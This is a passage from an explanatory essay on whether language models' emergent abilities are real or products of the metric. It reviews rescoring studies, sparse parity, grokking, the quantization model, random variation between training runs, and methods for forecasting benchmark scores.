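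Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to scale through the loss. The loss on a token is −ln p, so p is e^(−loss), and the chance of getting T tokens right is e^(−T × loss). If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, the exact-match score also follows a smooth curve, with a long flat stretch at the start. Brando Miranda told AIhub (2024) that this flat stretch appears even when the answer is a single token, because the formula for p already contains the exponential.

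The same formula limits how much the metric can explain. If the loss follows a power law, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models but doesn't make it steeper on the usual chart, where each step multiplies the computation by ten. The steepness depends on how fast the loss on the task falls. For GPT-3's score on three-digit addition to rise from 8% to 80%, the formula requires the loss per token to fall to about one eleventh of its earlier value. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that at the rate Hoffmann's team measured on ordinary text, halving the error takes about 90 times as much training computation. At that rate, the improvement in addition would have taken about seven million times as much computation, but it took only 14 times as much.

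So either the loss on sums fell far faster than the loss on ordinary text, or the formula is too simple. Many tests always take the model's most likely token, which adds another threshold and can make the rise steeper. Exact-match scoring can hide the early part of an improvement, but it doesn't explain why the improvement was so fast.

### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors aren't independent but defend independence as an approximation. The shape of the exact-match curve depends heavily on this assumption. At p = 0.9, independent errors give an exact-match score of 35%. If errors cluster completely, so that every answer is either all right or all wrong, the score is 90%, and it rises in a straight line with p, without a step. If errors spread out as evenly as possible, every answer contains exactly one error, and the score is zero. Exact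 match then stays at zero until p passes 0.9 and climbs to 100%, a sharper step than the one in the table.

Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.99 on half the questions and 0.41 on the rest. The average is 0.7, for which the table gives a score of 3%. The actual score is 45%, nearly all of it from the easy half. Scores on a test of mixed difficulty therefore tend to rise earlier and more gradually than the formula predicts.

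Averaging easy and hard questions together can also create a jump, as Zhao points out. For example, four models of increasing size might score 60%, 50%, 40% and 60% on the easy half of a test, and 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on the hard half. The overall score is 40% for the first three models and 55% for the fourth. Scores on the hard half rose by 10 points each time, but falling scores on the easy half cancelled the first two gains. Zhao recommends checking scores separately by difficulty before claiming that an ability emerged.

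### Tests too small to see small improvements

A model can't score between 0% and 1% on a test with 100 questions. If its true accuracy is 0.1%, it has a 90% chance of getting every question wrong and scoring zero. The test would need about 3,000 questions to give that model a 95% chance of getting at least one right. Three models with true accuracies of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% will probably all score zero on the 100-question test, although accuracy rises tenfold from each model to the next.

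Exact match makes this problem worse because it pushes small models' scores below what the test can register. Scoring individual tokens helps because the success rates are higher and 100 ten-token answers provide 1,000 tokens to count.

Another remedy is to sample far more answers from each model. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for doing this, called PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. A model that succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts then scores 0.01% instead of zero. The researchers found that small models improved consistently on tasks where ordinary tests showed only minor gains.

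Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute the jumps to gaps between model sizes, like the one in the Gopher family. When they ran their experiments, OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

The team's first test used those four models, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model saw two solved examples, then had to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers or add a pair of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on four- or five-digit answers showed the familiar jump.

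The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the right one. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. Since the outputs were identical, the difference between the two curves must come from the metric.

On a larger set of test questions, every model, even the smallest, scored above chance under exact match. The exact-match score also fell by roughly the same factor with each additional digit in the answer, as the formula predicts. This gives the independence assumption some support, at least for arithmetic.

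Four models are not many for showing that a curve is smooth, though, especially with such a wide gap before the last one. Edit distance can also rate a badly wrong sum as nearly right, which is the problem Berti and colleagues raised with partial credit. Miranda defends this kind of scoring by pointing out that schools also give some credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one, and nobody concludes that the pupil can't do mathematics.

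### The survey of BIG-Bench

For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-Bench, because most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities were private. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should show up under every reasonable metric, while one created by the metric should show up only under harsh ones.

They first used a formula from BIG-Bench's creators to give each set of results an "emergence score". The formula divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. A family that scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, from smallest model to largest, gets 40/10, or 4, while one that scores 2, 3, 2, 3 and 50 gets 48/1, or 48. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence.

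A high emergence score is only suggestive, so they also used a list of cases that Jason Wei had picked by hand. All of these cases fell under four metrics, and more than 92% fell under just two, exact match and multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because these two metrics were also very common. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes filtering BIG-Bench for another purpose. At one stage, 57 of the 67 remaining tasks (85%) used multiple choice or exact match. If the whole benchmark is similar, most of the jumps would have appeared under these metrics even if the choice of metric had no effect on whether a jump appeared.

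Rescoring is better evidence here too. BIG-Bench includes the LaMDA models' outputs, so the team could rescore tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple choice grade, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. When there are two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct one, so lower is better. If that probability rises from 0.40 to 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60 as the models grow, multiple choice grade goes 0, 0, 1, 1, while the Brier score goes 0.36, 0.27, 0.23, 0.16.

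The metric doesn't completely explain the jumps. A model's answer to a single multiple-choice question changes from wrong to right when the correct option becomes the most probable, but a test score averages over many questions. The score jumps only if many answers change at about the same scale, and the metric alone doesn't cause that.

Chance may explain some of the other cases. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues estimate about a million). Even if only one in a thousand looked like a jump by accident, someone searching all of them would find dozens.

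### Jumps made on purpose

As far as the team knew, nobody had seen sudden abilities in networks that process images. For the third test, they tried to create some by changing only the metric.

| Networks and task | Measure that improved smoothly with size | Stricter metric that produced a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders, which compress a small photograph and then rebuild it | Average squared error | Share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff |
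| Transformers that classify handwritten characters | Share of single characters classified correctly | Share of short sequences with every character right |
| Convolutional networks, a common design for images, that classify handwritten digits | Share of single digits classified correctly | Share of sets of up to five digits with every digit right |

The jump in the last row was especially clear when the researchers plotted only a few network sizes. Miranda described these experiments to AIhub as the reverse of the first test, in which the researchers had removed a jump in GPT-3's results by replacing a harsh metric with a soft one. Here they produced a jump by replacing a soft metric with a harsh one.

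The vision experiments show that a metric alone can produce a jump, since the networks were the same under both measures. But a jump can have more than one cause, so the metric may not be the explanation in every language model.

### A jump depends on the axes

A jump is a property of a curve drawn on particular axes. Anyone can straighten a rising curve by stretching one of its axes, or turn a straight line into a step by squeezing one. The horizontal axis matters as well as the metric. Fogelson and colleagues show that exact match, under the formula above, rises very gradually when plotted against training computation and more abruptly when plotted against its logarithm, which is what researchers usually use. (That can't be the whole story for arithmetic, where Wei found a spike on an ordinary axis too.)

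Calling an ability sudden therefore requires a reason to prefer one scale. Physicists often have such a reason for changes of state, which they describe with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other, such as the magnetisation of a piece of iron. McKenzie notes that finding the right order parameter often takes brilliant insight and has led to Nobel Prizes. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent for language models.

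One possible rule is to trust whichever metric people chose before they saw the results. In a LessWrong discussion of the mirage paper, a commenter argued that accuracy passes this test because nobody designed the BIG-Bench tasks to show emergence, whereas critics picked edit distance afterwards to remove a known jump. Another replied that partial credit is an obvious idea, and that schools limit its use mainly because marking is expensive. The Brier score dates from 1950 and was already one of BIG-Bench's metrics, so it passes too. The rule slightly favours accuracy but doesn't settle the matter.

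Other candidates make the same progress look very different. Suppose three successive models get each step of a job right 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the time. Each step would take a person one minute, and one mistake ruins the job.

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Progress appears to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps done correctly | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | Level off |
| Loss per step | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.001 | Level off |
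| Log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 | Continue in a straight line |
| Length of job, in human working time, that the model completes half the time | 7 minutes | 69 minutes | 11.5 hours | Accelerate |

Loss follows a well-studied trend, but as one LessWrong commenter complained, nobody knows at what perplexity a model can reorganise a large program on its own or do new research in biology.

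On a log-odds scale, a rise from 1% to 10% is about the same size as one from 90% to 99%, so the scale shows early progress that accuracy hides. Fogelson and colleagues favour a closely related scale, the number of nines in a model's reliability, as an explanation of how benchmark scores grow. They point out that this number rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, as does an index that other researchers built from many benchmarks. But if researchers choose a scale because it makes progress look steady, they can't use it as evidence that progress is steady.

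Chess has had both kinds of scale for decades. A player's Elo rating is logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points with each version, its expected score against the same opponent might go from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. To the opponent, the program would seem to become unbeatable within two or three versions, even though its rating rose by the same amount each time.

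The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR made popular, measures the length of a job in human working time, which is easy to understand and closer to what employers pay for. Fogelson and colleagues explain its fast growth with the same model of independent steps. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the job a system can complete, so steady proportional gains in reliability make the horizon grow exponentially. The time horizon can therefore grow rapidly while progress on a test of single steps looks slow.

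Usefulness is the most relevant scale for many purposes, but it differs between users. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One has to check the code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. The other wants to hand over the longest job that a model can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Once the success rate between checks is close to 100%, the first engineer will notice less and less difference between new models, while the second will keep noticing large differences. Both are measuring correctly, so a claim that AI improved suddenly, or that it didn't, is incomplete unless the speaker specifies what they want AI to do.

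### What a smoother score leaves open

The public version of the argument claimed more than the evidence supported. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a Stanford HAI article from when the paper first appeared, Rylan Schaeffer said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The article concluded that nobody needs to worry about stumbling on it by accident. But the published paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and states that nothing in it rules out such abilities in language models.

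Later work supports the narrower claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures. Du (2024), for example, reports such changes.

In the rescoring experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues also knew where the jumps were before they looked for a measure that removed them. For addition, a smooth measure is fairly easy to choose in advance, because the answer is a short string of digits and each digit can be right or wrong. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak argues that for many real tasks nobody knows how to break the work into simpler parts with predictable success rates, especially before anyone has solved the task. Without that breakdown,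 researchers can't measure p, the success rate on each part, or know how many times to multiply it by itself.

Finally, a score that improves smoothly can still have sudden consequences. Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete jumps gradually higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Measuring height instead of success gives a better picture of the training, but the athlete still has to clear one metre. Many reasoning tasks are similar, since one wrong step can ruin everything that follows.

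There may also be abilities that don't depend smoothly on token probabilities. Slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) raise this doubt and note that abrupt transitions are common in mathematics. For example, if someone keeps adding random links between points, groups in which every point is linked to every other tend to appear once the links reach a certain density. Another question in the slides is whether the argument still applies to reinforcement learning, since it starts from a scaling law for loss.

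The difference between scores and consequences matters most for dangerous abilities. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some of the harm depends mainly on whether a model crosses a threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice reliably through the key steps of making a weapon. A model that gets most of those steps right may be nearly harmless until a small improvement makes it dangerous. Developers could see a warning in steady improvement on the individual steps, but only if they had identified those steps and tested the model on them before it mastered the last one.

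## Do jumps survive when the measure is smooth?

Small tasks with known answers give the clearest tests of whether a jump survives a smoother measure, because researchers can also check whether anything changed inside the network.

### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, a network receives a string of random bits and must determine whether a few of them contain an odd number of 1s. It has to learn from examples which bits matter. With three relevant bits, the function is the sum digit of the full adder, which takes only eight NAND gates. Finding the bits is harder, because a string of 50 bits has 19,600 possible sets of three, and a set with two right bits and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than a coin toss.

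In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many types of network on this task, including small transformers and even single neurons with unusual activation functions. In almost all of them, the error rate stayed flat for most of training and then dropped quickly. The loss did the same, so harsh scoring can't explain the plateau.

The network does not seem to find the right bits by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and in a million trials no run did. Runs that started from the same weights also finished at similar times, even when they received different examples.

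The paper's theory explains this better. From the first step, training pushes the weights on the relevant bits slightly harder than the others. These weights grow throughout the plateau, but the output doesn't improve until they stand out from the noise of the rest. When Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, it rose steadily while the loss stayed flat.

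They also analysed a simplified network that splits its input into blocks, each with one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums together. With three blocks, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 1, each weight w grows at a rate of w² and equals 1/(1 − t) after time t. The table shows this growth for blocks of 10,000 bits. The irrelevant weights stay at 1 and together produce noise of about 100 (the square root of 10,000), so the relevant weight has little effect until it approaches 100.

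| Time | Relevant weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.00% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.00% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.97% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 49.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 7% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.1% |

The network performs barely better than chance for 97% of its training, then solves the task in the last 3%. Barak and colleagues prove that for this design, the share of training spent on the plateau approaches 100% as the number of bits grows. Yet 1/w falls in a straight line from the start. Plotting it would let someone predict the sudden improvement, but choosing that quantity requires knowing how the network solves the problem.

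The plateau depends on the network's design as well as the task. In two designs of wide network whose neurons raise their input to a power, the error fell at a steady rate from the start, so the same ability can arrive suddenly in one network and gradually in another.

### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues discovered grokking in 2022, when they trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic modulo 97. In one run on modular division, the network got its training examples right within about a thousand steps, but took nearly a million to do as well on the rest of the table.

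In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a network does during such a delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network represents each number as a rotation. For example, 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn and 50 becomes 50/113. Together they make one full turn and 37/113 of another, so the answer is 37. The network does this at five rotation speeds at once and combines the results.

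Because the researchers knew the method, they could remove everything except the rotations from the network's output and measure how well the rotations alone predicted the answer. They could also remove only the rotations and see how much the network still relied on memorised answers.

| Passes through the training data | Loss on new examples | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | The network memorises its training examples |
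| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | The rotation method forms, and the network relies less on memory |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls sharply | Training removes what is left of the memorised answers |

This jump also appears when performance is measured by loss instead of accuracy. Even with the rotation method mostly in place, the network's memorised answers spoiled its output on new examples for as long as they remained. The change looks gradual only under a measure that isolates the rotation method.

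Grokking is a poor model for pretraining, though. It happens when a network trains on a small set of examples over and over, whereas developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times. Sparse parity is a closer match, because most of Barak's networks received fresh examples at every step. (With a small fixed set of examples, they grokked too.)

### How sharp parts add up to a smooth whole

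If networks learn individual skills abruptly, why does the overall loss fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta. The model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The share of tokens that depend on the kth most common skill follows a power law:

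p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly skills become rarer, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the loss on a token is b before the model learns the skill it needs, and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of about

L = a + (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

This is a power law in n, plus a floor of a. A simple example has α = 1, b = 1 and a = 0. The constant ζ(2) is about 1.645.

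| Skills learned (n) | Share of tokens that need the nth skill | Average loss (exact sum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.608 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.135 |
| 8 | 0.0095 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.0024 | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.0006 | 0.019 |

As the number of learned skills, n, grows, each doubling of n comes closer to halving the loss. Learning the 16th skill lowers the model's average loss by only 0.0024, but it lowers the loss from 1 to 0 on the tokens that need that skill. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the loss also follows a power law in size.

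Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 sparse parity tasks at once. Each task had its own three relevant bits out of 100, and some tasks came up far more often than others. The average loss followed a power law. But training on each task failed below a rough network size or amount of data, and succeeded above it.

This proves that total loss can fall smoothly even when individual skills appear suddenly, so a smooth scaling law is no evidence against sudden abilities. But the researchers built the data out of separate skills. When they examined about 10 million tokens of real text with the Pythia models, an open family of language models, they found that the loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens but improved at several sizes on most.

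They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute with curves alone, because an abrupt curve can be attributed to one skill and a gradual curve to many. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

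### Looking for hidden jumps

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for sharp changes under a smooth loss curve. The researchers track the loss on each token separately, split the movement of the network's weights into separate directions, and estimate how much of the change in each token's loss came from movement in each direction. A program then groups tokens whose losses changed at similar times.

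They tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Carrying a 1 is a natural skill to look for, but it is hard to detect in the ordinary loss curves. When the program grouped tokens by those curves, at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. With the new method, 97% of the tokens in one group did. The program had no information about carrying, so this is good evidence that the method finds real skills. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups of tokens that matched grammatical patterns, such as the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause.

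The evidence that these skills arrived *suddenly* is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues place each breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most, but even a gentle curve has such a point. They found that 36% of the groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss levelled off, but this mainly shows that learning continued without appearing in the overall loss.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested for a cause of these jumps. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten times at each size, changing only the random starting point. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of digits that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The probability it gave to the right digit stayed close to zero for much of training, then jumped between two consecutive saved copies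 of the model.

At the same time, some of the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, switched from attending almost everywhere to attending to particular tokens, such as the previous one or the digit to copy. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the leap and imposed them on the version of the model from just before it. This closed most of the performance gap between the two versions without changing any weights.

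This experiment shows that the leap reflects a change in the model, but not exactly how sudden the change was. The saved copies were 1,000 training steps apart, so a gradual change over a few hundred steps would look instantaneous. Probability is also a less neutral measure than it seems, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is invisible on an ordinary chart even though it lowers the loss by 4.6.

A second set of experiments connects this result to sparse parity. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to produce 16 bits, each the parity of three input bits. The loss fell in steps as the model learned one output bit after another. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right input bits, the steps disappeared and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The delay comes from the search for the relevant inputs, since the calculation is easy once the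 model has found them.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues had earlier found a similar change in larger experiments. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that they studied 34 transformers, and that every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Earlier text in the prompt lowered the loss by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 afterward. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, appeared at the same time.

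Because the measure is a difference in loss, all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused the change. But the change came at about the same point in training for models of different sizes, so an ability can appear abruptly during training even if the smaller models in a family have it too. By contrast, larger models learned Baherwani's tasks earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned them, so a chart of finished models would show the ability appearing as size increases.

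A November 2025 study of a much smaller model adds little. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Around the 240th epoch, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, while the loss fell smoothly. They interpret this as a transition that is not visible in the loss. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so this is another exact-match measure, and the metric argument predicts the same result.

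### A loss threshold in larger models

The best evidence from models of a more practical size comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main ones had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested the models at regular intervals on 12 benchmarks and plotted each score against pretraining loss instead of model size.

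Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained long enough to match a large model's loss also matched its scores. This helps explain why the size thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported kept changing.

On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. These were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of primary-school word problems. The word problems require a written answer, so learning to pick a letter on multiple-choice tests can't be the whole explanation. RACE, a reading test with the same format as MMLU, was one of the eight that improved from the start.

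Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but this didn't require the models to get better at identifying the correct option. Summed over the four options, the score averages 1.5 for a model that always gives option A a probability of 1, and 0.75 for one that always gives each option 0.25. Before the threshold, the models never beat 0.75. Some of the smooth improvement that critics have found with the Brier score could therefore come from models becoming less overconfident.

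After the threshold, scores climbed gradually as the loss kept falling, so the curve bends rather than jumps. The study also didn't apply a continuous measure to the word problems, where exact-match scoring is most likely to hide early progress. The value of 2.2, like the floor E, applies only to one dataset, so it isn't directly comparable to the losses that companies publish.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

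Opposite trends also cancel out in real benchmarks. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in six benchmarks by how well smaller models did on them, then compared 56 models on each group. As training computation increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until both were rising, and then the overall score rose sharply.

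One of the hard questions, about which way heat does *not* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics, shows how a model can get worse as it grows. Small models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct answer and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "not". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the "not" does worse than one that guesses.

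Sorting the questions by difficulty may create some of this pattern. The smallest models spread their probabilities evenly, so they score about the same on every question. If slightly larger models are more confident without being more accurate, they will be right on some questions and wrong on others by chance. Sorting by their results would then label the first group easy and the second hard, and the two groups' scores would appear to diverge. But this can't explain why scores later rise in both groups.

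Wu and Lo scored the models on a continuous measure based on the share of probability each gave to the correct option. The jump disappeared on a Persian question-answering test but remained on MMLU and arithmetic, so the choice of metric explains some of the jumps in their data but not others.

### The same model trained again

Most charts of emergent abilities show one training run at each model size, because large runs are expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times to see how much depends on chance. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any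 digit of the answer.

This can produce a jump even when there is no threshold. Suppose a run scores either 0% or 90%, and the chance of scoring 90% at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs rises steadily, from 9% to 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. But someone who trains one model at each size might get 0%, 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears at the fourth size. Another lab could repeat the experiment and find it at the second.

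In the addition task, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but the longer sums required a minimum number of layers. One-layer models never managed them, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers. Most runs succeeded only in still larger models. An ability can therefore become possible at a size well below the one at which people first notice it.

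Zhao and colleagues didn't have the resources to train a larger model from scratch hundreds of times, so they started with Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, and randomised the last attention layer and the output layer. They trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions.

| Model and share of MMLU questions in training | Accuracy across 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, 5% | Most near 0% |
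| 0.5 billion parameters, 10% | Two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters, more than 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 10% | All around or above 25% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the copies near 0% weren't giving valid answers. The copies differ mainly in whether they relearned the multiple-choice format, which is a modest skill. But the split also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, though not in the ordinary training loss. Two models can therefore have the same training loss and still differ in what they can do.

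### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that not every jump comes from the metric. In several, the loss itself changes abruptly, and in Baherwani's, the researchers found the components responsible and could switch the ability on early. It is much less certain that the same thing happens in the largest models. Baherwani's models had less than half a billion parameters. Du's largest run used about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the 10^26 ceiling for most Claude models of 2026. None of the experiments involved reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the progress.

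The choice of tasks also makes jumps more likely. Researchers study sparse parity because a partly right solution gets no credit, so training has only a faint signal to follow until the end. Most useful abilities improve a model's score even when partly learned. For example, a model that knows some chemistry predicts chemistry papers better than one that knows none.

A benchmark score jumps only if many of the questions need the same skill that the model lacks. That skill could be following the answer format, as in the Qwen2.5 experiment, or in-context learning, as in the work on Basque that Berti and colleagues describe. Models tend to acquire such general-purpose skills early. Research-level problems each need a long and different list of skills, so I expect scores on them to rise more smoothly, apart from any jumps caused by exact-match scoring of long answers. A new general-purpose skill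 could still lift many scores at once, and the small experiments give no reason to think that models have already learned all such skills.

### What would settle a given case

To find out why an ability seems to jump, researchers would need to train several models at each of many closely spaced sizes, saving copies often during training. They would score every copy by its loss on the correct answer, use enough questions to detect small changes, and plot easy and hard questions separately.

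If the loss on the correct answer falls at a steady rate through the apparent jump, the jump comes from the metric. If each run changes gradually when the questions are separated by difficulty, the jump comes from averaging them together. If runs of the same size split into successes and failures, and only the proportion of successes changes with size, the location of the jump is partly luck. But if the loss in individual runs stays flat and then drops over many consecutive saved copies, the model itself has changed quickly.

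If transplanting a few components from a later copy of a model into an earlier one produces the ability, those components were what the earlier copy lacked, even if a different axis would straighten the curve. Baherwani and colleagues have already done this for the repeated digits. To settle how sudden the change was, they could retrain one of their models, save it every ten steps around the leap instead of every thousand, and plot the loss on the right digit.

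## Can an ability be predicted before it appears?

Forecasting an ability is a fairer test of whether it was predictable than rescoring old results, because a forecaster has to choose the metric before seeing the result. A researcher who already knows where a jump is can try metrics until one gives a smooth curve, which shows only that such a metric existed. If each of 20 metrics independently has a 10% chance of looking smooth by luck, the chance that at least one does is 88%.

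An ability is much easier to forecast if small models already succeed occasionally, because the forecaster only has to work out how fast the score will rise. If every existing model does no better than chance, the forecaster has to predict when the ability will first appear. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, call this harder problem "emergence prediction" and write that no known method could solve it.

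### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, the company predicted how well the model would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. The forecast used only models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and had four steps.

1. Let each small model attempt each exercise many times, and record the share of attempts that work (the pass rate).
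2. Take the negative logarithm of each pass rate and average it over the exercises.
3. Fit a power law that relates this average to training computation.
4. Extend the power law to GPT-4's computation.

For a single exercise, the numbers might look like this.

| Training computation | Negative log of the pass rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.15 | 32% |
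| 1,000 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 75% |

The middle column halves at each step, so someone with only the first few rows could work out the rest, even though the pass rate starts close to zero.

OpenAI sorted the exercises into six groups by difficulty and published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

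However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest exercises. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so the method needs exercises that every small model solves at least once. It can predict how an existing ability will grow, but not when a new one will appear, which was most likely to happen on the excluded exercises. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, scores on a test called Hindsight Neglect had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company said it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

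### Loss first, then score

Another approach is to predict a model's loss and then convert it into a score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the scores of two larger models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training all the small models took about 1% of the computation used for the two larger ones.

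First, they fitted a formula like Hoffmann's to predict the "task loss" from the number of parameters and training tokens. Task loss is the model's average error on the correct answers to the test's questions, so it is much more specific than the loss on general text. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve that converts task loss into accuracy.

The forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both large models on four of eight tests, including MMLU. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. There the first step predicted too high a loss, and the accuracy forecasts missed by about 17% of the true score. The team had excluded two other tests because their results were too noisy.

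The question format made the forecast easier. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by picking a letter, or researchers can measure the probability it assigns to the full text of each answer. Bhagia's team used the second format because models can't reliably pick letters until they have several billion parameters, so the team didn't have to predict when that ability would appear.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that predicting a model's loss first, and then its score from that loss, makes predictions worse because any error in the loss carries over into the score. At Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of accuracy, much as OpenAI had done with pass rates. When they predicted the scores of models with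 up to 6.7 times as much computation as those in the fit, the average error was 1.5 points, compared with more than 4 points for two-step methods. The two-step curves often fit the small models better but predicted the large ones less accurately.

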